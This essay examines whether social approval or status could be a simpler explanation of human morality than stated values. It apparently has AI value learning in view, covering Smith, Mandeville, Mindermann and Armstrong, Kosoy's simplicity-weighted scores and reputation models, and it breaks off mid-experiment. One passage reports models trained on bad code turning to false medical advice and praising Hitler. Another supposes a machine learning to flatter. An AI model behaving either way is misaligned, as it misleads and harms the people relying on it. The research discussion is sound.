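# Social approval and status-seeking as simple explanations of human moral behavior

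## What it would mean for approval or status to be the goal behind moral conduct

Social approval and status-seeking are among the oldest explanations of moral behavior. People who give to charity, keep promises or refuse to cheat usually cite moral values such as fairness, honesty and care for others as their reasons. Much of the same conduct also earns them approval, and since at least Plato some writers have suspected that approval is the real aim. This suspicion now matters in artificial intelligence too, where some researchers want machines to infer what people value from their behavior. If such a method also favored goals with short descriptions, it might select "be approved of" as a simpler explanation of human morality than a long list of principles.

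### Five goals behind one gift

Suppose a woman gives $5,000 to a children's hospital, which engraves her name on a plaque in the lobby. She may want the children to get better care, in which case the plaque is a side effect. She may want approval, which is other people's favorable attitude toward a person or an act, and enjoy having visitors read the plaque and think well of her. She may want a good reputation. Reputation is what others believe about a person's character, which affects how they treat that person later. If she is a lawyer, for example, clients who think she is generous may trust her with more work. She may want status, which is a person's rank in the respect or deference of a group. Status is called prestige when others give it freely and dominance when someone takes it by force or threat, and a hospital plaque can bring only prestige. Or she may care about her self-image,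 which is what she believes about her own character and can matter to her even when nobody else is watching.

A woman who donates to a children's hospital may want approval, status, the later benefits of a good reputation, or healthier children. These goals usually lead to the same act, so an observer learns little about her motive from one gift. They would lead her to react differently in some situations, however. A whole town can enjoy approval at once, but one donor rises in rank only if another falls, so a status-seeker minds when her neighbor gives more, while an approval-seeker need not. Someone who wants only the later benefits of a reputation has no use for the admiration of strangers she will never meet again. A donor who wants healthier children will give elsewhere if she learns that the hospital wastes her money, whereas one who wants approval need worry only if other people find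 out.

Bénabou and Tirole (2005), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, point out that anonymous gifts typically make up less than 1 percent of all donations, although they carry the same tax deduction, and take this as a sign that donors want recognition. But leaving one's name on a check takes no effort, so the figure shows only that donors rarely turn recognition down, not how many would have kept their money without it.

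The two economists also offer a compact way to write down a mixture of goals. They use a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. In simplified notation, and leaving out material rewards, a person who gives the amount a gets

U(a) = v·a − C(a) + x·[p·E(v | a) − q·E(m | a)]

Here v is how much she cares about the cause, and C(a) is what giving costs her. The terms in the bracket represent her reputation. E(v | a) is how much observers think she cares about the cause after seeing her give an amount a, and E(m | a) is how greedy they think she is. The weights she puts on those impressions are p and q, and x is how visible the gift is. When x = 0, the bracket drops out, and only her care for the cause can make her give.

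The weights p and q cover two reasons for wanting esteem. A person may enjoy it in itself, or she may want it for the jobs, partners and friends it brings. Bénabou and Tirole allow for both and do not need to separate them, though other cases might require it. Adam Smith observed in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* that men have thrown away their lives for a renown they could no longer enjoy. Unless they were thinking of their heirs, those men wanted admiration for its own sake. The equation can also be read with the giver as her own audience, later judging her character by what she did. The bracketed term then still counts when she gives in secret.

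Value learning is the task of inferring such a function, which describes what people want, from their conduct or other evidence so that a machine can pursue it. Many functions will fit the same conduct, so a learner needs some way to choose among them. For instance, it could score each function higher for fitting the conduct better and lower for being longer.

### Effect, function and motive

People often confuse three claims about approval and morality. The first is that moral conduct wins approval, which is a claim about its effects. The second is that people evolved to behave morally because ancestors who did so won approval, and with it partners and allies, which is a claim about evolutionary function. The third is that a donor gives in order to win approval, which is a claim about motive, the goal that guides her choice. Only the third would make approval her goal, and the first two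 do not establish it. Similarly, a father caring for his sick child is not thinking about his genes, even though parental love presumably evolved because it helped parents' genes survive.

*The Co-evolution of Honesty and Strategic Vigilance* distinguishes the evolutionary role of reputation from a person's own motives for helping. When people choose partners by reputation, an individual gains by convincing others that he cooperates well, and different motives could lead him to do so. Someone following the "calculated Machiavellian strategy" wants material benefits, predicts how each act will affect his reputation, and helps only when he expects to gain. Someone else might simply like helping, because evolution favored a taste that reliably impressed partners. Reputation explains how both motives arose, but only the calculating person stops helping once he is sure that nobody will find out.

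Researchers who study how humans learn and enforce social rules disagree about whether people follow norms for their own sake or as a means to something else, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020). The entry also reports a finding that is hard to explain if people follow norms only out of calculation. People routinely cooperate in games even when they know that they are anonymous and will play only once. Theorists sympathetic to evolved norm psychology reply that these players have internalized cooperative norms and follow them even when nothing enforces them.

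### Only goal, largest goal, or one among several

The claim about motive can be that approval or status is the only goal behind moral conduct, the main one, or one of several. One clear case of someone making a sacrifice to do right, with no prospect of approval, would refute the "only" version, at least for that person. Hardly anyone disputes the "one of several" version, since refuting it would require showing that being observed makes no difference to anyone's moral conduct.

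Most of the disagreement is over "largest", the vaguest of the three. Suppose the hospital donor would have given $4,000 in secret and gives $5,000 with the plaque. Recognition then accounts for a fifth of her money. Suppose a second donor also gives $5,000 but would have given nothing in secret. Across the two, $6,000 of the $10,000 depends on recognition, so approval is the larger motive by money. By number of donors, it is the main motive for one of the two. Anyone who calls approval the largest goal has to specify which measure they mean.

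### From Glaucon's ring to hidden motives

In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon presents the view that people act justly only for rewards and reputation, though he does not share it and wants Socrates to refute it. He distinguishes goods that people want for their own sake, goods such as health that they want both for their own sake and for their results, and goods such as medical treatment that they put up with only for the results. Most people, he says, place justice in the third group. He supports their view with a thought experiment in which a shepherd called Gyges finds a ring that makes him invisible and uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the kingdom. Glaucon argues that if a just man and an unjust man each had such a ring, they would soon behave alike.

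The ring of Gyges doesn't test the desire for approval alone, because an invisible man escapes prison and revenge as well as blame. If he steals, we can't tell which of these had kept him honest. Glaucon offers a better test when he imagines a just man whom everybody believes to be unjust, and who stays just until death even as others scourge and torture him. "There must be no seeming," Glaucon insists, because if people honor the man for his justice, nobody can know whether he acts for the justice or for the honor.

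In *The Fable of the Bees* (1714), Bernard Mandeville, a Dutch-born physician in London, credited the growth of moral ideas to skillful politicians who harnessed pride and shame, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Mandeville*. In Mandeville's story, rulers could never pay people enough to restrain their appetites, so they used praise, which costs nothing. They flattered people by describing a noble class that masters its passions and a base class that obeys them, and pride made people want to belong to the noble one.

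Mandeville anticipated the objection that some people do good in secret. He answered that such people enjoy contemplating their own worth, and that this pleasure is itself pride. This answer shifts from approval to self-image, and once both count as pride, it is hard to think of any conduct that would count as evidence against his view. He also grants that pity can move people without any thought of praise. Someone who saves a baby from falling into a fire does it to avoid the pain of watching it fall. Mandeville refuses to call this virtue, but it is still a motive for helping other than approval, so even he does not hold that approval is the only goal of helpful conduct in general.

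Smith complained that "splenetic philosophers" attribute to vanity what they ought to attribute to a better motive. He accepted that people love praise, and thought that nature had made other people's approval agreeable "for its own sake". But he thought people also love praiseworthiness, meaning that they want to be "the natural and proper object of praise" even if no one ever praises them. As evidence, he gave cases in which the two desires can be told apart. Praise for things we did not do gives little satisfaction. Men who had successfully hidden terrible crimes have confessed and accepted punishment because they could not bear deserving the blame. Mathematicians take public neglect calmly because they can be sure of their proofs, while poets, who cannot be sure of their merit, are hurt by hostile reviews. This contrast suggests that people want praise partly as evidence that they deserve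 it.

The wish to know that one deserves praise explains only part of the desire for it. A litigant who just wanted to know that he was in the right would never bribe the judges, and Smith conceded that people well above the common level have sought praise by unfair means. He thought that even the person acting may not know how much the desire for praise and the desire to deserve it each contributed. One observer's anecdotes cannot establish those proportions, but the distinction matters to anyone trying to specify the goal. Actual approval depends on what the audience happens to believe, while praiseworthiness depends on what a fair and well-informed spectator would think. A machine that confused the two would learn to flatter people's audiences. Praiseworthiness also differs from self-image, because a person who cared only about self-image would be satisfied by a comfortable illusion about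 their own character.

The idea entered modern social science in a more general form. The game theorist John Harsanyi (1969), in *Rational-Choice Models of Political Behavior vs. Functionalist and Conformist Theories*, examined a "conformist" approach that explains shared patterns of behavior by social values people absorb while growing up. He held that two interests, economic gain and social acceptance, explain most of what people do. This is close to the "largest goal" version, except that it ranks economic gain alongside approval and covers all behavior. The claim is appealing because it is simple, and Harsanyi explained in a footnote why simplicity matters. A theory with as many adjustable parameters as observations will always fit them, so agreement confirms a theory only when it has far fewer parameters. Explanations by approval can fail this test, because a theorist who may decide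 after seeing the act whose approval the person wanted has added an adjustable parameter for every case.

The most sweeping recent version is Simler and Hanson's *The Elephant in the Brain* (2017), in which a software engineer and an economist argue that charities and other venerated institutions "serve covert agendas alongside their official ones". In Conversations with Tyler's *Robin Hanson on Signaling and Self-Deception (Ep. 35)* (2018), the economist Tyler Cowen asked Hanson for a crude estimate of how much human behavior comes from signaling, which means showing others one's qualities or loyalties. Hanson answered "well over 90 percent" for a rich society. Signaling is broader than seeking moral approval, however, since people also signal wealth and wit. Simler and Hanson make a more modest claim in their introduction, where they write that several motives often drive a behavior, some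 of them unconscious, and that the hidden ones are large enough to show up in national economic data.

Medicine is one of their main examples. Hanson argues that people push care on one another to show concern, and take little interest in which treatments work because neither the patient nor the onlookers know. The earlier example of the wasteful hospital follows the same pattern. This is some evidence that people are seeking approval, but a sincere helper who trusted doctors too readily would behave in much the same way.

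Lying is hard and other people watch for signs of it, so, according to the book's chapter *Self-Deception*, the surest way to convince them of something is often to believe it oneself. If so, the donor's honest account of her reasons is weak evidence of her motives. Cowen's best objection, which concerned function and motive, was that humans did not evolve for a world in which 74-year-olds visit the Minneapolis Institute of Art, and that such visits may be an accidental result of old tendencies, with no signaling at the margin. Hanson replied that people still respond to evolved cues, such as whether a thing is expensive or difficult. That may well be true, but a visitor could respond to those cues without wanting to impress anyone.

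### Where doing right and winning approval diverge

If sincere reports aren't enough to tell which goal people are pursuing, the evidence has to come from choices in which the goals would lead to different acts. Experimenters often use the dictator game, in which one person divides money with another who has no say. A player who cares only about money keeps all of it, so any transfer needs another explanation, and the experimenter can vary who sees the split. The review *Goal-directed, habitual and Pavlovian prosocial behavior* reports that anonymity greatly reduces willingness to share, though it also cites a study with a contrary result. A drop under anonymity shows that an audience matters, while the amount people still give unseen is evidence about their other motives.

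For someone with a single goal, the predictions would run roughly as follows.

| Goal | A useful gift that nobody will ever learn of | A useless gift that everybody admires | A right act that everybody condemns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping | Gives | Does not give | Acts, if it helps |
| Approval | Does not give | Gives | Does not act |
| Later benefits of reputation | Does not give | Gives, if the admirers can repay her | Does not act |
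| Status | Does not give | Gives, if it raises her above rivals | Does not act |
| Self-image | Gives | Gives, if she can believe it useful | Acts, if she judges herself by her own standards |

Complete secrecy is rare. Discover Magazine's *Larry David and the Game Theory of Anonymous Donations* describes work by Hoffman, Hilbe and Nowak, who write that "donations are never fully anonymous" because a few insiders usually find out. Those insiders are likely to infer that the donor was not after quick fame, so a hidden gift can win warmer approval from a smaller audience. *The last will* goes further, finding that researchers can almost never confidently rule out reputational motives outside the laboratory. It examines bequests because the giver will not be alive to benefit from any gain in reputation.

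Public condemnation is a harder test than secrecy, because a person must give up approval to do the right thing, whereas secrecy only removes the chance of gaining it. Glaucon imagined such a case, but people are also condemned for good deeds in real life. *No good deed goes unpunished* (Raihani and Power, 2021) reviews cases in which very generous people lose their good reputation or are ostracized or punished, especially when observers suspect a selfish motive or think the generosity harms them. People often respond by playing down their good deeds, so modesty alone doesn't show that someone is indifferent to approval.

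The importance of approval as a goal is clearest when a person believes an act is right but expects everyone whose opinion she values to think worse of her for it, and foresees no later vindication. If approval is her only goal, she will not do it. If it is the largest of several goals, we would expect her to do it mainly when the disapproval is mild or the good at stake is great. If it is a minor goal, we would expect even severe disapproval to change her decision only rarely.

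## How a simplicity-weighted score compares approval with stated values

Every possible course of conduct is the best way to pursue some goal. The hospital donor perfectly maximized the utility function that gives 1 to a year in which she did exactly what she did last year and 0 to every other year. A man who spent the same year insulting his neighbors maximized the corresponding function for his own conduct. *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* (2024), which looks for ways to tell goal-directed conduct from random conduct, notes that every policy, meaning a complete rule for what to do in each situation, is optimal for some function that scores actions.

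A function that only repeats the donor's diary cannot predict what she will do if the hospital takes down the plaque. Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, helps because "she wants approval" is far shorter than a diary, but it is not enough by itself.

### Why simplicity alone does not reveal a goal

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) divides a person into two parts, a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function gives a number to each action in each situation according to how much she wants it. The planner turns those wants into conduct and contains all her skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R), and has to infer both R and p from it.

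The policy does not determine which pair of planner and reward function produced it. For any reward function, one can define a planner that ignores it and produces π regardless, and that pair fits the policy perfectly. The donor may want approval, or healthier children, or the hospital's ruin, and for each there is a planner under which she writes the same check. Watching her for longer would not help, because Mindermann and Armstrong already assume that the observer knows what she would do in every situation. The ambiguity could also be harmful if a machine acts on her behalf. Whatever it does, there is a reward function that fits her conduct and under which the result is at least half as bad as the worst thing the machine could have done.

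Theorists usually get around results of this kind by assuming that simpler answers are more likely. Mindermann and Armstrong tried this, measuring simplicity by description length, K, the number of bits in the shortest program that produces a thing. They then constructed absurd pairs that all yield π. In one, a woman has no wants at all, and her planner happens to produce π. In another, she wants to do exactly what π prescribes and always does what she wants most. In a third, she hates doing what π prescribes and always does what she wants least. Each pair takes only a few more instructions to write down than π itself. No pair that fits can be much shorter than π, because anyone who has the pair can run p on R and get π. The absurd pairs are therefore among the shortest that fit.

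Reversing the goal also adds almost nothing to the length of the program. A woman who wants approval and is fairly good at getting it behaves exactly like a woman who wants contempt and is correspondingly bad at getting it. Adding two minus signs turns a program for one into a program for the other.

The argument also requires the sensible pair to be clearly longer than the absurd ones, which Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture but do not prove. A sensible account of a person has to separate her wants from her errors, which takes a lot of detail. In one experiment, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about which choices were rational, and even the same person's judgments differ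 from day to day.

One critic on the forum LessWrong replied by applying the same argument to physics. The laws of nature and the starting conditions of the universe together produce everything that happens, much as a planner and a reward function together produce behavior, and absurd pairs of laws and conditions are just as easy to construct. Yet the critic expected few philosophers of science to conclude that simplicity cannot be used to find the laws. The reply suggests that the conjecture needs more support than it has, though it does not show that the sensible account of a person is the shortest one.

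Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people tend to want or how rational they are, and that it cannot get these from observation. They point out that people must already share some of these assumptions, since people routinely agree about what someone else wants.

### Fit minus description length

Vanessa Kosoy, who is developing a mathematical theory of agents for AI alignment, has proposed a score that includes one such assumption, that a person's actions serve their goals better than random actions would. The score is part of PreDCA, a protocol in which an AI would work out who its user is and what that user wants.

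To score a candidate utility function U, first find how well the person's actual policy π* does on it. Then draw policies π at random and find the probability that one of them does at least as well. The fit is

g(U) = −log₂ Pr[U(π) ≥ U(π*)]

If one random policy in 1,024 serves the goal as well as she does, the fit is 10 bits. If half of them do, it is 1 bit. Kosoy then combines fit with simplicity:

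Pr(U) ∝ 2^(−K(U)) / Pr[U(π) ≥ U(π*)]

Here ∝ means "is proportional to". Taking logarithms turns this into a subtraction:

log₂ Pr(U) = g(U) − K(U) + constant

The simplicity-weighted score is the right-hand side without the constant. Each bit by which a goal leads doubles the odds in its favor, so a ten-bit lead multiplies them by about a thousand.

This handles the absurd pairs well. If we suppose the donor craves contempt, almost any random policy would serve her better than what she did, so the fit is close to zero. If we suppose she wants nothing, every policy does equally well and the fit is exactly zero. The diary function gets the highest possible fit, because only an exact copy of her conduct does as well on it. But its description has to spell out that conduct. If she made 40 yes-or-no choices that follow no pattern, the diary function gets 40 bits of fit and takes 40 bits to write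 down, so it gains nothing.

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy presents this reasoning as a reply to Mindermann and Armstrong, who had argued that behavior alone cannot reveal a goal. It doesn't contradict their theorem, because it uses a different criterion. They count the combined length of the planner and goal and require the pair to reproduce the behavior exactly, while Kosoy counts only the length of the goal and requires the behavior to be effective at achieving it. That requirement is a normative assumption, but a mild one that most people would accept about most of their neighbors.

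Some related measures do not distinguish pursuing a goal from working against it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) scores how well a goal predicts what an agent does, and under its definition a policy that does as badly as possible on a goal can score as high as one that does as well as possible. A man who did everything he could to annoy people would then count as strongly directed at approval. That is reasonable for detecting whether conduct has anything to do with approval, but a machine designed to help him would need to distinguish seeking approval from avoiding it.

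### Forty chances to help

Suppose a man has 40 chances to help someone, each a yes-or-no choice. He helps all 30 times when other people can see him and 4 of the 10 times when nobody can. A random policy flips a coin for each choice.

If the goal is "be approved of by actual observers" and observers approve of help, only his behavior when seen matters, and he helped all 30 times that somebody saw him. A random policy that flips a fair coin each time would match that record with probability 2^(−30), so the fit is 30 bits.

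"Help always" counts acts of help in all 40 choices, and he managed 34. Of the 2^40 possible sequences of choices, 4,598,479 contain at least 34 acts of help, so the fit is

g = 40 − log₂(4,598,479) ≈ 17.9 bits

Before description length is counted, approval leads "help always" by about 12 bits. If the two goals had descriptions of equal length, the odds would favor approval by roughly 4,500 to 1. "Help always" can win only if its description is more than about 12 bits shorter than approval's.

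Another possible goal is "be approved of by an imagined observer", someone he pictures watching him at all times. The imagined observer sees all 40 choices and approves of help in each, so this goal fits any sequence of choices exactly as well as "help always" does. Its fit is also 17.9 bits, and recording more choices of this kind would not break the tie, so only the goals' lengths could decide between them. Separating them with evidence would require a different kind of choice, such as whether to give a useless gift that the imagined observer would admire.

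He may also have more than one motive. Suppose he wants approval above all, but between two courses that win equal approval he prefers the one with more help in it. To match him on this mixed goal, a random policy must help all 30 times in public and at least 4 times in private. The fit of each goal, in bits, depends on how often he helps unseen:

| Unseen acts of help, out of 10 | Approval of actual observers | Help always, or approval of an imagined observer | Approval first, then helping |
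|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 9.8 | 30.0 |
| 4 | 30.0 | 17.9 | 30.3 |
| 7 | 30.0 | 26.6 | 32.5 |
| 8 | 30.0 | 30.3 | 34.2 |
| 10 | 30.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |

If their descriptions are equally long, approval scores better than "help always" with up to 7 unseen acts of help, and "help always" scores better with 8 or more. The mixed goal never fits worse than either of them, but its description has to include both motives and their ranking. With 4 unseen acts, adding the taste for helping improves the fit by only 0.3 bits, which is almost certainly less than the number of bits needed to describe it. The method would therefore select approval as the man's only goal, even though he helped four times with nobody watching.

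That seems harsh, and the reason is that the method uses coin flips as its model of random conduct. A coin flip would produce help 5 times in 10, so helping 4 times in 10 looks like indifference. But helping usually takes some sacrifice, and a person with no interest in it would rarely help. If random policies helped only one time in ten, the four unseen acts would add 6.3 bits to the mixed goal's score, and approval's lead over "help always" would shrink from 12.1 bits to 7.7. Whoever sets up the method has to choose what counts as random conduct, and in a case as small as this one, that choice can decide the result.

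A goal's description length matters less as the record grows, because it stays the same while fit increases with the evidence. With a hundred times as many choices in the same proportions, approval would get 3,000 bits of fit and "help always" about 1,566. That gap of about 1,400 bits would outweigh most disagreements about which goal is simpler.

### Long records and Kosoy's later measure

Unfortunately, a long record also makes a better version of the diary function possible. A commenter on a summary of Kosoy's protocol asked what happens once a person's choices outnumber the bits it takes to specify his brain. The function "do exactly what this brain would do" fits every choice, and once it contains the whole brain, it doesn't grow with the record. In the example, approval doesn't predict the unseen quarter of the choices, so it falls one bit further behind the copied brain with every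 four choices. Eventually the copied brain scores better, and selecting it teaches the machine nothing about what the man wants.

Coin flips are again the source of the trouble, since almost any orderly conduct is wildly improbable by their standard. A later measure of agency in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, which Kosoy calls ADAM, uses the length of programs instead. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, write it as

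g(π) = sup over U and M of [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ]

The minimum runs over all policies π′ that do at least as well as π on the utility function U. M is a universal computer that represents the agent's beliefs, because what an agent finds simple affects what it expects. "Sup" means the highest value that any choice of U and M can reach or approach. The score is the length of the shortest rule of conduct that would serve the goal as well as the agent does, minus the length of the goal and the beliefs, with the goal and beliefs chosen to make this difference as large as possible. "Win at chess" is a good explanation of a grandmaster's moves because it is short, while a rule for playing that well is presumably long.

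A function that only describes imitating the brain no longer scores best. The shortest policy that imitates the brain equally well is the brain's own, which is about as long as the function, so the difference between their lengths is close to zero. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealized agent with unlimited computing power, scores infinity. An agent that a computer can run scores at most about the length of its own program, and Kosoy suggests reading the score as the number of bits in that program that contribute to its agency.

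Another commenter objected that, because of this ceiling, ADAM gives low scores to some very short programs that pursue a goal extremely well if they can run for long enough. A short program can play perfect chess, for instance, by trying every possible continuation, and hardly anything could be more single-minded. Kosoy accepted the point and said she regards ADAM in this form as a toy model. A realistic version would also count the time a program takes to run.

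The same weakness shows up in the example of the 40 choices. "Always say yes" is about the shortest possible policy, and it wins full approval and gives full help. By ADAM's standard, the 30 bits of fit disappear, and only the lengths of the goals separate them. In real life, a rule that won approval for a lifetime would be long, since a joke that wins approval at a wedding may lose it at a funeral. Even so, the measure works better for goals that are hard to achieve than for small kindnesses.

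Kosoy also hoped that an ideal agent's conduct would determine its goal. She conjectured that if two utility functions have the same AIXI policy, then near any given history each is a rescaled copy of the other. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* now notes that the conjecture is false as stated, though other versions may hold. In an approval version of one counterexample from the discussion, an agent wants an unbroken run of applause. Under one utility function, each round is worth half as much as the round before, and under another it is worth a third as much. Given reasonable prior beliefs, always doing what brings applause is best under both. An observer therefore can't tell from conduct alone which function the agent has, but a machine acting for the agent might face gambles that the two functions rank differently.

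Nobody can calculate any of these scores for a human being. No general procedure computes K, and ADAM requires a search over all utility functions and all universal computers. Xu and Rivera therefore estimate a substitute. They generate some policies at random, and others by drawing a random reward function that leaves many situations unrewarded and finding a near-optimal policy for it. They train a classifier to tell the two kinds apart. In simulated worlds with 10 states and 4 actions, the best clue was whether a policy got stuck repeating a single state, which random policies do more often. This gives some indication of whether conduct has a goal, but not of which goal it has, so the lengths for approval and stated values are still open to argument.

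### Whether approval has the shorter description

The case for approval starts with the fact that a full statement of ordinary morality would be very long. "Keep your promises" needs exceptions for promises made under threat, promises to do wrong, and trivial promises that stand in the way of saving a life. Honesty, fairness and care for others need their own exceptions, along with rules for what to do when they conflict. A function for approval can be much shorter because the people around the donor already apply these exceptions and rules when they judge her. The function only has to refer to their verdicts, giving a high number when they think well of her and a low one when they think badly of her.

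This does shorten the description, but care for others can be shortened in the same way. "Give people what they want" also refers to attitudes in other people's heads and doesn't list what would be good for them. Both functions have to specify how to locate people in the physical world and read their attitudes, so most of their length is the same. They differ only in "what they want" and "what they think of me", and there is no obvious reason why the second should be shorter. Approval does cover more of morality. People generally approve of someone who tells an unwelcome truth or pays a debt to a rich man who has forgotten it, and it is less clear that giving people what they want would produce either act. So approval may be shorter than a long list of principles and fit moral behavior better than benevolence does, without beating any single rival on both length and fit.

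An explanation based on approval also has to specify whose approval matters and under what conditions. If there are eight possible audiences, such as family, colleagues, neighbors or God, choosing one takes 3 bits. Choosing among four levels of how well informed the audience is takes 2 more. Specifying whether the audience is real or imagined takes 1 bit, as does specifying whether its verdict counts now or in the long run. These 7 bits use up more than half of approval's 12-bit lead in the example, leaving it 5 bits ahead. If the audience can vary from one act to the next, specifying it takes 3 bits per act, or 120 bits for 40 acts, which is three times what the best possible fit could save. This quantifies Harsanyi's warning about adjustable parameters.

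These counts also depend on the programming language. Approval could be a basic word in one language and a long subroutine in another. Mindermann and Armstrong note that switching languages changes every description length by at most a fixed amount, but that this amount can be arbitrarily large. Kosoy's ADAM has the same limitation. A lead of 12 bits means little unless people agree on a language beforehand, though a lead of 1,400 bits is much harder to overturn by switching languages.

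A 2026 debate on LessWrong concerned a related question, whether human values have a low-dimensional core, meaning that a small number of underlying quantities, perhaps ten, might account for most of what people prefer. The original post suggested that the brain steers behavior through a narrow channel, and that people's values look inconsistent because the channel loses information. Such a core would make values much easier to learn. Using a published formula for how many demonstrations a machine needs, the post estimated at least 20 billion for complicated values and about 200 times fewer for simple ones, which is still around 100 million. Its author was confident in the direction of this estimate but not in the numbers, and proposed a test. If the core has about ten dimensions, predictions of people's answers to questions about their values should stop improving much after about 150 comparisons.

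One participant cited language models as support. Researchers have found that models trained to write bad code may also start giving false medical advice and praising Hitler, and that one or a few directions in a model's internal activity often control all of this behavior. That makes good and evil look like nearly a single scale. Another participant answered that a model probably has only one or a few directions for "elephant" as well, yet nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending it a single number. The direction works only because the rest of the network already contains the concept. The first participant replied that some models that represent goodness fairly well fit into 8 gigabytes, along with everything else they encode. That puts an upper limit of 64 billion bits on the length of an approximate description of goodness, which is far too loose for choosing between approval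 and helping.

The elephant argument seems right, and it applies to approval too. "Be approved of" is only three words long because the reader already knows what people are and what it means for one person to think well of another. A program that started from physics alone would have to define all that, and one that already contained human concepts could probably refer to kindness or honesty just as briefly. The shortness of the English phrase is therefore very little evidence that approval is a simpler explanation than stated values.

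Another argument in the debate is that a simple reward in the brain does not guarantee simple values, because a person's experience adds information that the reward did not contain. Even a child who started with only a desire for approval could grow into an adult whose values require a long description.

### What fixes the content of approval

Explaining behavior by what other people approve of works only if their approval depends on something besides what others approve of. In an imaginary village where everyone wants only approval and approves of whatever the others approve of, everyone would help if they all admired helping, and everyone would refuse if they all despised it as a sign of weakness. Nobody would have a reason to change in either case. Since the villagers have the same goal in both cases, their desire for approval explains why they conform, but not why they help.

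One extra bit would record which of the two villages this is. But actual moral codes differ from their alternatives in many ways, and recording every difference would mean writing out the code itself.

The objection has less force when a machine studies a single person. It can then treat everybody else as part of her surroundings, so their verdicts are facts about the world, and the length of the moral code doesn't count toward the length of her goal. But suppose the machine describes a thousand villagers together. It could write the code out once, either as what the villagers approve of or as what they value, and then add a short statement for each villager that he or she wants approval, in the first case, or follows the code, in the second. The two descriptions are about equally long, so most of approval's advantage comes from not counting the length of the audience's moral code.

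A defender of the approval explanation can avoid the circularity by separating what people want when they act from what they approve of in others. Each villager might approve of help because he would like to receive it. The desire for approval would then explain why people help, and the audience's self-interest would explain why helping wins approval. This theory is coherent and keeps the goal short, but it concedes that people want something other than approval, at least when they are judging rather than acting. Self-interest also can't easily explain all of their judgments. People admire a stranger who hid refugees in another country eighty years ago, though they gained nothing from it. If they admire her because they care about what happened to the refugees, they already have the values that the desire for approval was supposed to replace.

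## Whether moral conduct pays in reputation and status

Approval is a more plausible goal if it brings benefits. Reputation can explain calculated kindness, or an evolved taste for helping, only if people benefit when others learn of their moral conduct. Theorists have worked out the conditions under which they should benefit, and experimenters have tested whether they do.

### Help from people who know your reputation

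Imagine a large population in which people meet in pairs and never meet the same partner twice. At each meeting one person, the donor, can give up an amount c so that the other, the recipient, gains a larger amount b. The recipient will never be able to repay her, but other people might. Biologists call this indirect reciprocity: people who help receive help from third parties who know about it. The mathematicians Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund, in *Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring* (1998), showed that it can sustain cooperation only if

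q > c/b

where q is the probability that a donor knows the recipient's reputation.

To derive this in simplified form, suppose almost everyone helps unless they know that the recipient has refused to help others. Over one turn as donor and one as recipient, a helper gives up c and receives b, for a net gain of b − c. Someone who always refuses gives up nothing, but he gets help only from donors who have not heard about him, so he averages (1 − q)·b. Helping yields more when b − c is larger than (1 − q)·b, which simplifies to q > c/b.

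If a favor costs $2 and is worth $10 to the recipient, helping pays better than refusing only when donors know recipients' reputations more than 20 percent of the time. A refuser gets $5 when donors know reputations half the time and $9 when they know them only 10 percent of the time, while a helper nets $8 in both cases. If the favor cost $9 instead, donors would need to know reputations more than 90 percent of the time. Reputation can therefore support favors that cost little and help a lot among people who know little about each other, but it supports large sacrifices for slightly larger benefits only where almost everyone knows everyone's record.

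*Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity* (Nowak and Sigmund, 2005) discusses a flaw in the simple rule. If a donor turns away a known cheat, observers who look only at her act will think worse of her. If she cares about her own reputation, she should therefore help the cheat. She then acts just like someone who helps everybody out of pure concern for them, although, as Nowak and Sigmund note, their intentions are vastly different. In simulations, such indiscriminate helpers can become common by chance, and people who never help then take over.

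Better rules excuse a refusal to help someone undeserving. Suppose people judge each other as either good or bad, and the verdict on an act can depend on whether the donor helped, the donor's reputation and the recipient's reputation. That makes eight possible situations, so a rule giving a verdict for each takes 8 bits to specify. Nowak and Sigmund report that only eight such strategies both produce cooperation and resist invasion by other strategies. Once we know a society uses one of them, specifying which takes only 3 more bits. This partly answers the worry that approval could attach to anything, because a society that keeps cooperating cannot approve and disapprove at random. However, a society in which nobody helps can also persist, so the models do not explain why approval attaches to helping in the first place.

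Experiments with real money have had mixed results on whether people profit from helping others. In one series that Nowak and Sigmund review, players who gave more also received more, but they ended up slightly poorer overall. In another, frequent givers often earned the most, but their advantage appeared only after about a dozen rounds, so a good reputation seems to take time to become profitable.

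### Generosity as a costly signal

Indirect reciprocity rewards people for being useful. A different theory, competitive altruism, holds that people try to outdo one another in generosity because generosity raises their status. *Giving for Glory in Social Dilemmas* (Hardy and Van Vugt, 2006) bases this theory on costly signaling, an idea that the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed to explain displays such as the peacock's tail. Only a healthy bird can survive the burden of the tail, so the tail is reliable evidence of health to rivals and mates. Large gifts can show wealth in the same way, since a person who earns £100 can give away £50 but a person who earns £40 cannot.

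For a gift to work as a signal, it has to require a sacrifice, be visible and reliably indicate some quality that observers care about, and it has to bring the giver enough in the long run to make up for the sacrifice. It does not have to do much good. Hardy and Van Vugt cite men in Micronesia who fish by torchlight even when other methods are more efficient, apparently because torch fishing is hard, skilled and easy for others to see. Chiefs in northwestern North America competed to impress their neighbors by giving away food and luxuries. The theory therefore predicts that people will sometimes knowingly choose a more impressive gift over a more useful one, which neither indirect reciprocity nor concern for the recipients easily explains.

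### Groups that honored their largest contributors

Hardy and Van Vugt tested whether generosity raises status by putting 66 students into groups of three. Each student received 100 pence and could keep it or put any part of it into a group fund. The experimenters doubled the fund and divided it equally, so contributors got back only two-thirds of each penny they gave. Only half of the groups then saw what each member had given. All the students rated each other on influence and leadership, chose a leader, and played again.

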